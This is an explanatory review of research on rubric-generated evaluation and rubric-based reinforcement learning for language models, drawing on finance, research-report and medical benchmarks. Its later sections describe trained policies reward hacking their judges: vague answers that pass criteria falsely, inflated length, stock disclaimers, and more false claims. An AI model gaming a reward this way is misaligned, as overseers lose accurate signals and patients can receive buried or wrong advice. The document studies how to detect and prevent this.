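Questions about company accounts often have definite answers, which makes it easier to see what a generated criterion lacks. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FinAutoRubric*, built a system that researches the answer before it writes the rubric. Experts supply general guidance on evidence, calculations and how to allocate points. They also screen a bank of model-written criteria for 200 common tasks. For each new question, the system then works in four steps:

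1. A model separates the general task from the particular companies, dates and figures, and looks for a matching task in the bank.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol searches for sources, runs calculations and writes criteria with the expected values.
3. Claude Opus 5 reopens the sources, repeats the calculations and returns any errors for correction.
4. A second review adjusts the points, within fixed rules that keep most of them on what the user requested.

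The system writes its rubrics without access to the answers they will be used to score. Lee and colleagues tested it on 125 questions from three benchmarks with expert rubrics, scoring eight models' answers to each question. Three other models marked the answers against the criteria by majority vote. None came from the rubric writer's model family, which reduces the risk of self-preference.

They measured rank agreement with Kendall's $\tau_b$. Take every pair of answers to a question, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that the two rubrics put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. $T_1$ and $T_2$ count the pairs that only the first or only the second rubric scores as a tie. Then

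$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_1)(C+D+T_2)}}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no overall agreement and −1 means opposite rankings. Eight answers make 28 pairs. If there are no ties, a $\tau_b$ of 0.62 means that the rubrics put about 81% of those pairs in the same order.

The table gives the results for BigFinanceBench, one of the three benchmarks. In the second column, an expert criterion counts as covered if a generated criterion has the same requirement. In the third, the two must also have the same expected value.

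| Rubric generator | Same demand | Same demand and value | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qworld | 91.8% | 24.1% | 0.42 |
| EvalAgent | 89.9% | 24.2% | 0.49 |
| TICK | 74.1% | 20.5% | 0.52 |
| RocketEval | 70.2% | 22.2% | 0.50 |
| One direct request to GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.1% | 32.5% | 0.49 |
| FinAutoRubric | 77.7% | 60.8% | 0.62 |

Qworld, which expands each question into many scenarios and perspectives, covered the most demands but had the lowest rank agreement. Suppose a company's debt ratio is 4.1, and five of eight answers give that ratio while three give a wrong one. All eight meet the criterion "calculates the debt ratio", but only the five correct answers meet "gives a ratio of 4.1". Adding criteria like the first raises coverage without helping to rank the answers.

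Including the expert values in a rubric doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. On FrontierFinance, FinAutoRubric matched 40.7% of the expert criteria, including their values, nearly twice EvalAgent's 21.5%. Its rank agreement was 0.51, compared with 0.54 for EvalAgent, a difference well within the margin of error. Lee and colleagues point out that the expert rubrics reward many facts that weren't requested. A rubric limited to the requested facts will differ from the expert rubrics and may be better.

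FinAutoRubric did best on the Finance Agent Benchmark, with 80.8% coverage and rank agreement of 0.68. Even there, its scores differed from those of the expert rubrics by an average of 19 points out of 100. Developers could use either rubric to compare models, but scores from the two aren't comparable on the same leaderboard.

### Finance analysts choose between the rubrics

These comparisons all treat the expert rubric as correct. To avoid that assumption, Lee and colleagues had three experienced in-house analysts compare the generated and expert rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which was which. The analysts preferred the generated rubric in 107 of 135 judgments and the expert one in 21, with 7 ties.

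The expert rubrics contained some plain mistakes. One for the restaurant chain Shake Shack included head-office costs in a measure of profit that excludes them. Another said two of Intel's divisions had shrunk in 2024, when both had grown. A judge that closely followed a rubric with errors like these would penalise correct answers.

The analysts also disagreed about what a rubric should reward. One preferred the expert rubric on only five questions, where the generated one gave too much credit for inputs and intermediate calculations. Another preferred it on only six, where the generated one gave too little credit for each step, because a grader then "can't show which quarter went wrong". Both views are reasonable, but no single rubric could satisfy both analysts.

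The reviewers' overall preference may partly reflect who they were. The tasks in the bank came from in-house analysts' questions, so the reviewers may share the standards built into the system. The blinding was also imperfect, because the generated rubrics allotted points in tenths and the experts used whole numbers. An analyst who noticed this could have learned to tell the two kinds apart without knowing the source of either.

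Another check used ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, for which experts had graded three model answers to each of ten finance tasks. FinAutoRubric matched the experts' choice of the better answer in 22 of 26 pairs, EvalAgent in 20 of 26, and the single request to GPT-5.6 Sol in 16 of 27. The sample is too small to show which of the top two is better. Lee and colleagues also haven't tested their rubrics as training rewards, so we don't know whether a model trained on them would give better financial answers.

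### Research rubrics drawn from existing answers

Experts also preferred generated rubrics in computer science. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that write long reports with citations. Its rubrics list the points a report should cover. Claude Opus 4 extracts these points from a pool of reports and merges them into one list.

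Five experts each chose five questions close to their own field. For each question, they read and ranked three reports, then ranked three rubrics: the one drawn from reports, one a model wrote from its own knowledge, and one people wrote for an earlier benchmark. Hwang and colleagues converted each ranking into three pairwise matches, so each rubric type was in 50 matches.

| Rubric | Matches won | Share of its 50 matches |
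|---|---|---|
| Drawn from reports | 35 | 70% |
| Written from the model's own knowledge | 20 | 40% |
| Written by people | 14 | 28% |

Each percentage is the share of matches that one type of rubric won against the other two combined, so the report-based rubrics didn't necessarily beat the human-written ones 70% of the time. The totals also don't show whether experts preferred the model's rubrics to the human-written ones, because the model's could have won anywhere from 10 to 20 of their 25 direct matches, depending on which rubrics beat the report-based ones.

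The instructions may have favoured the report-based rubrics. Experts judged the rubrics on coverage of important content, comprehensiveness and usability, and the first two favour a fuller list. The experts had also just read three reports, so a list drawn from similar reports would look complete. A report-based rubric will probably miss anything that every report in the pool omits, as a pseudo-reference would, and a reader who relies on the same reports may not notice.

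Experts may also like a rubric but disagree with its scores. In a larger test with 600 pairs of reports, scores from the report-based rubrics matched an expert's preference, including ties, on 47.3% of pairs. Two experts agreed on 55.0%. Hwang and colleagues then tested 60 pairs in which experts also rated how well each report covered what they expected. The rubric scores agreed with these ratings on 58.3% of pairs, but with the experts' overall preferences on only 25.0%. The rubrics seem to measure coverage moderately well, but experts also care about other things, such as whether the citations support the claims.

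### What the better substitutes had to work with

A model that writes a rubric from the question alone can draw only on its training. Chen and colleagues distinguish criteria based on the task from those based on existing answers or on outside knowledge, such as professional standards. The more successful rubrics in medicine, finance and research all used something beyond the question, but how well a rubric worked also depended on what was added.

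In finance, checking the facts helped more than reusing stored criteria. When Lee and colleagues removed the fact-checking reviews, the share of BigFinanceBench criteria matched with their values fell from 60.8% to 41.9%, and rank agreement fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Removing the bank of tasks with stored criteria lowered them only to 56.0% and 0.58. The bank helped most with financial projections and valuation comparisons, where the method matters as much as the figures. Even without the bank, the system followed the experts' general principles, so the experiment doesn't measure everything their guidance contributed.

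Retrieved expert material also has limits. In the Health-SCORE experiments, a retrieval-only baseline scored 30.7%, slightly below the 32.1% for rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from scratch. A rubric written for another patient can help identify what to check, but it won't contain details specific to the current patient, such as the right dose.

### The cost of expert rubrics

None of these studies reports what an expert rubric costs, but some report how long the work took. HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months. Health-SCORE contrasts this with the several weeks that two experts spent checking its 29 criteria. This comparison understates the work behind Health-SCORE because it leaves out the physicians who wrote the original criteria. The time saving comes from reusing the 29 criteria on new questions.

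Having experts check the results is also expensive. Hwang and colleagues paid their experts an average of $31 an hour. Ranking three reports took an expert 45 to 50 minutes and cost about $25. When the expert also judged relevance, coverage and citations, the work took 90 minutes and cost about $46. At those rates, having two experts rank three reports on each of 100 questions would cost around $5,000.

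In finance, rubrics also go out of date. New company filings change the correct figures, so experts have to revise a benchmark question by question. FinAutoRubric reduces this work by having experts write their guidance once. However, it allows the writing model up to an hour per question and the reviewing models up to another 50 minutes, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this costs more than the simpler generators. They don't report the price of running the models, so we can't tell whether it costs less than an analyst's time.

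## When rubric training makes answers longer and less accurate

A rubric that ranks finished answers well can still be a poor training reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, May 2026) examines how this happens by following policies from the untrained model to the end of training. Three of its six authors also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the two papers use similar set-ups. The new paper trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, comparing 16 rollouts per question, and one of its judges is GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the rewards in the earlier paper.

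The reward can mislead in two ways. The judge may pass criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may mark every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer because the rubric leaves out something that matters.

### Two judges and a panel to check them

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the policy four times, once with a weak judge and once with a strong judge in each of two domains, medicine and science. The questions and criteria came from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. These rubrics are long, with about 26 criteria per question in a sample of 500.

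To choose the judges, the researchers had several models mark answers from the untrained policy and compared those marks with the majority verdict of a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The table gives false passes, where a model marked "yes" but the panel's majority verdict was "no", as a share of all marks.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | False passes, medicine | Agreement, science | False passes, science |
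|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (not used) | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The panel also served as the reference during training, so the results depend on how well it marks. On about 3,200 marks from experts in each field, the panel members' balanced F1 was between 0.79 and 0.81. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.80, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, and we can't assume that the panel is right when the two disagree. GPT-4o-mini was only 4 to 6 points behind GPT-OSS-120B, so a developer might have considered it good enough based on a test of finished answers.

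### The exploitation rate

As training goes on, the judge begins to pass criteria that the policy's answers used to fail. The exploitation rate is the share of these new passes that all three panel models reject:

$$E=\frac{\text{newly passed criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{all newly passed criteria}}$$

Early in medical training with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had started to pass. By the end, that share had risen to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

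Ordinary marking errors account for part of this. Suppose answers truly meet 30% of the criteria, which is close to the panel's figure for the untrained model. At the error rates measured before training, the weak judge would pass 33.5% of the criteria, and about 31% of those passes would be false. For the strong judge, 15% of passes would be false. The strong judge's exploitation rate stays near what we'd expect from its usual mistakes, while the weak judge's climbs to about twice what we'd expect from its own.

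The 65% rate covers only new passes, so it doesn't mean that most of the policy's score was false. The rate can also rise because real improvements run out. If the policy gains 100 passes early on, 39 of them false, and 40 later, 26 of them false, the rate goes from 39% to 65% even though there are fewer false passes. The panel's scores fit this explanation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by the middle of training and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's reward was highest at the end.

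A more capable policy didn't prevent exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Three recurring marking errors

For each false pass, GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's explanations, then wrote one sentence on what the judge had failed to check. A smaller model sorted these sentences into types, and three types came up repeatedly. The criteria below are adapted from the paper's examples, and the answers are made up to show each error.

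| Marking error | Criterion | Answer that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | Lists at least three symptoms of anaemia | Names tiredness and pale skin |
| Treats an implied point as if the answer had stated it | Advises the user to see a healthcare provider before acting | "Doctors often treat this with iron tablets" |
| Accepts the right topic in place of the right claim | States that plasma increases more than red cells in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood | "Pregnancy causes many changes in the blood" |

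Each error rewards the policy for mentioning a subject without giving the information the criterion requires. Vague sentences are easier to write than correct ones, so when the judge accepts both, training does little to steer the policy toward correct ones.

Some of these cases may be disagreements about strictness. GPT-5.4 was on the panel that had rejected the criteria, and it was instructed to explain how the judge went wrong, so it couldn't conclude that the panel had been too harsh. The ClinConsensus tests showed that physicians also disagree about answers that only imply a required point.

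Marking errors can be studied more cleanly with a judge whose bias is known. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that earlier work documents such failures but overlooks their causes. It describes a testbed where researchers plant a chosen bias in the judge and study how it triggers reward hacking during training.

### HealthBench scores during training

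HealthBench offers a check that doesn't depend on the panel. At regular intervals, GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies' answers to the same 1,000 conversations against the physicians' criteria.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

For the first 200 steps, the choice of judge changed the score by only about a point. After that, the policy trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gain (19% by the paper's own scores, though the paper reports 25%). The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until step 350 and then held nearly all of its gain. On this measure, the weak judge's errors wasted the second half of training, but the policy still finished well above its starting point.

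A developer who watched only the weak judge's reward would have missed the turning point. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign, the self-internalization gap, that needs no outside judge. The policy writes an answer with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers then calculate how much less probable that answer is when they remove the rubric. If training has taught the policy to write such answers without seeing the rubric, the gap should be small.

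The measure correlated strongly with the panel's score in all four runs (0.91 to 0.97). In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping where this measure was best would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the judge's reward was highest. Both losses are small, so the measure seems more useful for detecting a problem than for recovering lost performance.

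One of the checks on this measure also shows how little of the rubric the policy learned. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when the criteria were in its prompt, while the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without them. Some of this gap is expected, because a criterion about plasma and red cells contains the fact that the answer should state. Training doesn't show the policy that text and only makes higher-scoring rollouts more likely.

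### A strong judge can still reward worse answers

The strong judge made marking errors much less often, so the researchers could test whether higher rubric scores meant better answers. They compared the trained policy's answers to 500 medical questions with the untrained model's. The same three frontier models judged the pairs, once with the rubric and once without.

They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 questions. The trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of these, while the reverse happened on 8.

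The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the change in a repeat of the comparison on HealthBench conversations. All changes are calculated from unrounded averages.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
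| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The trained policy's answers covered more but were wordier, less relevant and less correct. Their average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or very roughly from 500 to 1,400 tokens. Compute as Teacher's penalty on answers over 750 tokens would have discouraged most of that growth.

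The damage was much smaller on HealthBench, where answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Among the 718 conversations with a majority winner under both methods, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 57%. A developer who tested only on HealthBench might reasonably conclude that the added completeness justified the longer answers.

In this comparison, the policy's raw HealthBench score rose from 21.2% to 30.8%, but whether that counts as an improvement depends on how heavily we penalize the extra text. The length correction from HealthBench Professional would reduce the gain from 9.6 points to about 5.6. The steeper correction that *KMed-31B Technical Report* applies to the Hard subset would turn it into a loss of about 1.2 points. Neither correction was meant for this test, but they give a rough idea of how much of the gain could be a reward for length.

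### How the judge affects length

In all four training runs, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one, in a slightly different evaluation from the one above. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons. Each run used a single random seed, so the size of each drop is uncertain, but quality fell in all four runs.

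Answers also grew less with the strong judge. Medical answers became 2.8 times as long with the strong judge and 4.1 times as long with the weak one. Science answers became 1.6 and 2.4 times as long, respectively. At 4.1 times the original length, the average medical answer would be about 8,500 characters, close to the training limit of 2,000 tokens. Without that limit, the answers might have grown further.

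A stronger judge doesn't always keep answers shorter. In experiments by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, training with the same GPT-OSS-120B as judge led to longer answers than training with GPT-4o-mini. Their judges gave one overall rating with the rubric in view, whereas the Scale AI judges marked each criterion. The rubrics and the policy also differed, so we can't tell which difference changed the result.

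Much of the extra length wasn't needed for a good rubric score. Liu, Harrington and colleagues also tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, LoRA produced answers averaging 1,629 characters, less than half the length from ordinary fine-tuning, and scored almost the same on HealthBench. In Health-SCORE, rubric training made answers shorter.

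### Could the judges just prefer short answers?

The verdict against the trained policy comes from models, which have biases. A bias towards length can't explain the verdict, because it would have favoured the trained policy's longer answers. But the judges could have been swayed by a preference for short answers, since Soumik found signs of one in an older Claude model.

However, all three judges in the Scale AI study preferred the untrained model: GPT-5.4 on 73.0% of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro on 72.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 68.0%. If Claude favored short answers more than the other judges did, we'd expect it to choose the untrained model most often, but it did so least often. Norman and colleagues also found almost no link between length and verdict for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, although they used a different prompt.

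The wording of the prompt is a bigger concern. The judges had no criteria written for the question, but they rated conciseness and relevance before giving an overall score. The prompt also included an instruction to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. This is sensible for judging medical answers, but the two models were expected to differ in this way, so the instruction specified which one should win. Asking only which answer was better would have been a fairer test.

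The correctness scale also puts long answers at a disadvantage because it counts errors. An answer with one or two false claims scores a 5 and one with three or four scores a 3, regardless of how many true claims the answer contains. An answer with 2 false claims out of 20 therefore scores higher than one with 4 out of 40, even though 10% of the claims are false in both.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* later gave some independent support. It trained Qwen3-4B with rubric rewards three times in each of four fields, then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compare the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. The table gives the average share of pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model's answer.

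| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, the result held up with a different policy, different judges and repeated training. In science, the two judges gave almost opposite verdicts, so the Scale AI finding is less certain in that field. In dialogue and writing, both judges preferred the trained policy. Rubric training therefore doesn't always make answers worse, and medicine may be especially vulnerable.

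Neither study had physicians or patients compare the trained and untrained models' answers. The Scale AI team checked its panel against experts on individual criteria, but not on choosing the better of two whole answers. Some patients might prefer the longer answer.

### Rubrics mostly reward including things

To see why the rubrics favoured these answers, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what they require. The table shows each type's share of the total weight and how often the answers met criteria of that type before and after training with the strong judge.

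| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Listing items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Clear style or communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Including a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentioning a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoiding a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
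| Containing no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The first five types are presence criteria, which carry 90.2% of the weight, and the last two are absence criteria, which carry 8.6%. The rest is unclassified. HealthBench is less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria, partly because its physicians wrote criteria with negative points.

The policy improved most on the disclaimer criteria. Its answers met them about 35 points more often after training, probably because one stock sentence can satisfy them on many questions. The gain on criteria for specific facts was only 12.5 points. Overall, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

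Presence criteria reward some accuracy, because an answer that must state a particular fact has to get that fact right. But they don't penalize false statements elsewhere in the answer. The 90.2% figure slightly overstates how much the criteria favor longer answers, because the study counts style criteria such as "uses clear, jargon-free language" as presence criteria, and extra text doesn't help an answer meet them. Without the style criteria, the figure is about 79%.

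After training, answers met the criteria for being error-free slightly more often, even though judges without the rubric rated them less correct. The two measures may cover different errors. A judge marking about 26 criteria at once may also not search a long answer very carefully for mistakes.

### More claims, and more false ones

Longer answers make more claims, and some of the additional claims are false. To test the connection, the researchers followed the same questions across eight points in training. Simply pooling all the answers would be misleading, because hard questions have both low rubric scores and many errors, which can make high scores seem to go with accuracy. They therefore subtracted each question's own average:

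$$\tilde{x}_{i,t}=x_{i,t}-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T}x_{i,s}$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is a measurement for question $i$ at point $t$, such as answer length, and $T$ is the number of points. The result is how far each measurement is above or below the average for its question.

| Correlation with | Presence criteria met | Absence criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | +0.53 | −0.01 |
| Number of claims | +0.44 | 0.00 |
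| Number of false claims | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.01 | −0.12 |

Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but not a larger share of false claims. "Less accurate" therefore mainly means more errors per answer. A patient could still be worse off, since one wrong dose can do harm even if the rest of the answer is correct.

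These correlations don't prove that the rubric caused the growth, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Subtracting each question's average removes differences in difficulty but not trends over training, and any two things that both rise during training will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. Comparing several answers to the same question from the same point in training would be more convincing, because the same policy would have produced them all.

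### Why an extra claim pays

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a rubric can reward length even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose that each claim in an answer has a 5% chance of meeting a given presence criterion and a 5% chance of being false. An answer with $n$ claims meets the presence criterion unless every claim misses it, and meets the criterion "contains no false claims" only if every claim is true. If presence criteria carry a share $w$ of the weight, the expected reward is

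$$R(n)=w\,(1-0.95^n)+(1-w)\,0.95^n$$

The table uses three values of $w$. The first is close to the balance in RubricHub and the second to HealthBench's.

| Weight on presence criteria | 10 claims | 20 claims | 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 77% | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With 90% of the weight on presence, increasing the number of claims from 10 to 30 raises the expected reward from 0.42 to 0.73. It also raises the expected number of false claims from 0.5 to 1.5, and the chance of at least one from 40% to 79%. The share of claims that are false stays at 5%, much like the flat error rate in the correlations. GRPO would make longer rollouts more likely because they score higher on average than shorter ones in the same group.

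With equal weights, the reward doesn't change with length, but only because the two chances are the same. If 1% of claims were false instead of 5%, the equally weighted reward would rise from 0.65 to 0.76 between 10 and 30 claims. The criterion about false claims is also all or nothing, so false claims after the first don't lower the reward any further.

The calculation suggests giving absence criteria more weight, and Mahmoud and colleagues name reweighting as a natural next experiment. But reweighting may not be enough. In the medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it brought no improvement, whereas combining the same criteria differently did.

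## Protocol-level rubrics: changing how the marks are combined

Most rubric rewards add up the marks, even when the weights are better chosen. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributed the harm to what the rubrics leave out. A later paper, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, tests whether adding up the marks causes the harm, and attributes it to compensation, in which meeting easy criteria makes up for missing a critical one.

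### Coverage up, appropriateness down

The ordinary rubric training in this experiment uses explicit aggregation. The medical questions and criteria come from the collection described in *RubricHub* (2026). The policy, Qwen3-4B, writes eight answers to each question for GRPO to compare. Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, marks the answers.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives the trained policy two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the usual score, based on the criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is based on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training.

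Averaged over three runs, ordinary training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and tested them every 50 steps, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test.

A developer who tracked only coverage would have seen steady progress. *RubricHub* reports that training with its rubrics raised Qwen3-14B's HealthBench score above GPT-5's, but we can't tell from that result what happened to appropriateness.

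One test message reads, "My baby has a fever." The ordinary policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency and without burying the referral in text. Wordiness can therefore lower appropriateness directly, which makes it harder to separate the effect of length from the effect of the reward.

The size of the fall also depends on the judge. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek, 19.3 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8.2 with Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek agrees only moderately with physicians, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

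### Turning 32 criteria into four dimensions

The proposed alternative, ProRubric, treats a rubric as a medical protocol, in which doing one step well doesn't make up for skipping another. It works as follows:

1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts the criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions.
2. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with a failure clause, a condition under which an answer fails the dimension whatever else it contains.
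3. Each dimension receives the combined weight of its criteria.
4. During training, the judge gives each dimension a single yes or no, and the reward is the weighted share of dimensions met.

Software checks that every criterion belongs to exactly one group, but nobody checks whether the paragraphs are medically correct.

One training question comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria, worth 233 points, become four dimensions:

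| Dimension | Points | An answer fails if it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency recognition | 59 | doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation, leaves out advice on not eating or drinking, or presents the case as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | lists only harmless causes, doesn't explain how the two pains could be linked, or gives a definite diagnosis |
| Expected tests | 36 | doesn't outline the tests or omits CT scans of both areas |
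| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon or ends without repeating the main safety message |

Suppose an answer meets everything except one 10-point emergency criterion. Under the ordinary sum, it scores 223/233, or 0.96. Under ProRubric, it loses the whole emergency dimension and scores 174/233, or 0.75. The general formula is

$$R=\sum_k v_k D_k,\qquad D_k=\prod_{i\in G_k} m_i$$

where $G_k$ is the set of criteria in dimension $k$, $v_k$ is their share of the rubric's total weight, and $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ (or avoids it, if it describes a fault) and 0 if not. The product $D_k$ is 1 only when every criterion in the dimension holds. In practice, the judge reads the paragraph and decides this directly.

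Grouping also makes the reward for meeting one criterion depend on how often the policy meets the others in the same dimension, so easy criteria met in isolation lose most of their value. Suppose the emergency dimension has four criteria and the policy meets each of the first three half the time, independently. If it goes from never meeting the fourth to always meeting it, the expected reward rises by only about 0.03. If the policy already meets each of the first three 90% of the time, the same improvement adds about 0.18.

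A high score on one dimension can still make up for a low score on another, as the researchers acknowledge. In the car accident rubric, possible causes are worth twice as much as recognising the emergency, so an answer can miss the emergency and still earn three-quarters of the reward. The failure clauses can also be too strict. A clearly written answer gets no marks for communication if it doesn't end by repeating the safety message, and this rule may encourage extra text.

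Before training the model, the researchers tested these incentives by editing its answers to 300 clinical questions. The table gives the average change in reward, in points out of 100. "Grouped" means ProRubric's groups with the original wording and no failure clauses.

| Edit to the answer | Ordinary sum | Grouped | Implicit aggregation | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
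| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the ordinary sum, an answer gains about 6 points when it drops its key advice and names one unexplained item. ProRubric removes most of that gain and penalises the needless test. But it deducts only 2.2 points for deleting the key advice, so it protects the central decision less well than its design suggests.

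### Criteria, length or addition?

The controls change one part of the medical training at a time. All scores in this table come from DeepSeek.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, length limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
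| Sum, one criterion added | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Grouped, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Implicit aggregation | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric, partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

ProRubric recovers 10.8 of the 28.1 appropriateness points lost under the ordinary sum, and its coverage is slightly higher. Compared with the untrained model, its appropriateness is still 17 points lower and its answers are more than three times as long.

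Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovers 8.9 points, so most of the gain comes from the grouping. The successful versions all stop rewarding each criterion separately, but the strict rule that every criterion must hold isn't essential, because marking each dimension from 0 to 3 works about as well as marking it yes or no.

Changing the weights didn't help, and the method of aggregation mattered more. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate items, and penalised needless tests. Fan and colleagues point out that developers can pair any set of weights with any method of aggregation.

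To test whether length was the cause, the researchers halved the limit on answers from 8,192 tokens to 4,096. Answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose by only 1.1 points, so the researchers conclude that length isn't the cause. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. If a referral is overlooked in any answer over 5,000 characters, cutting the answer from 11,700 to 6,800 wouldn't help.

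The version of ProRubric with partial credit provides better evidence that how the marks are combined makes a difference even when answer length is nearly the same. Its answers are almost as long as those from the ordinary sum, yet they score 10 points higher on appropriateness.

The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting from its starting version. At its strongest setting, it restored most of the lost appropriateness, but coverage rose by only 1.8 points instead of 5.5. The researchers say that the penalty works only by stopping the policy from learning. That may be right, but these answers were also close to their original length, so the test doesn't show whether appropriateness recovered because the policy learned less or because it wrote less.

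A weaker KL penalty worked much better with ProRubric than with the sum. ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, with answers averaging 4,900 characters. The sum reached only 27.9 on appropriateness, with answers averaging 12,300 characters. ProRubric with a weaker penalty looks better than ProRubric alone for a developer who wants some of the coverage without most of the damage.

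In one result, adding a criterion also helped, which doesn't fit the claim that only changes in aggregation help. The new criterion required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, and it had the average weight of a whole dimension. Under the ordinary sum, adding it recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping. Under ProRubric, it raised appropriateness to 43.1.

The researchers reasonably don't count the added criterion as part of ProRubric, because it resembles what the physicians' criteria measure. Still, the result suggests that the problem comes from missing criteria as well as from adding up the marks, much as the earlier paper argued.

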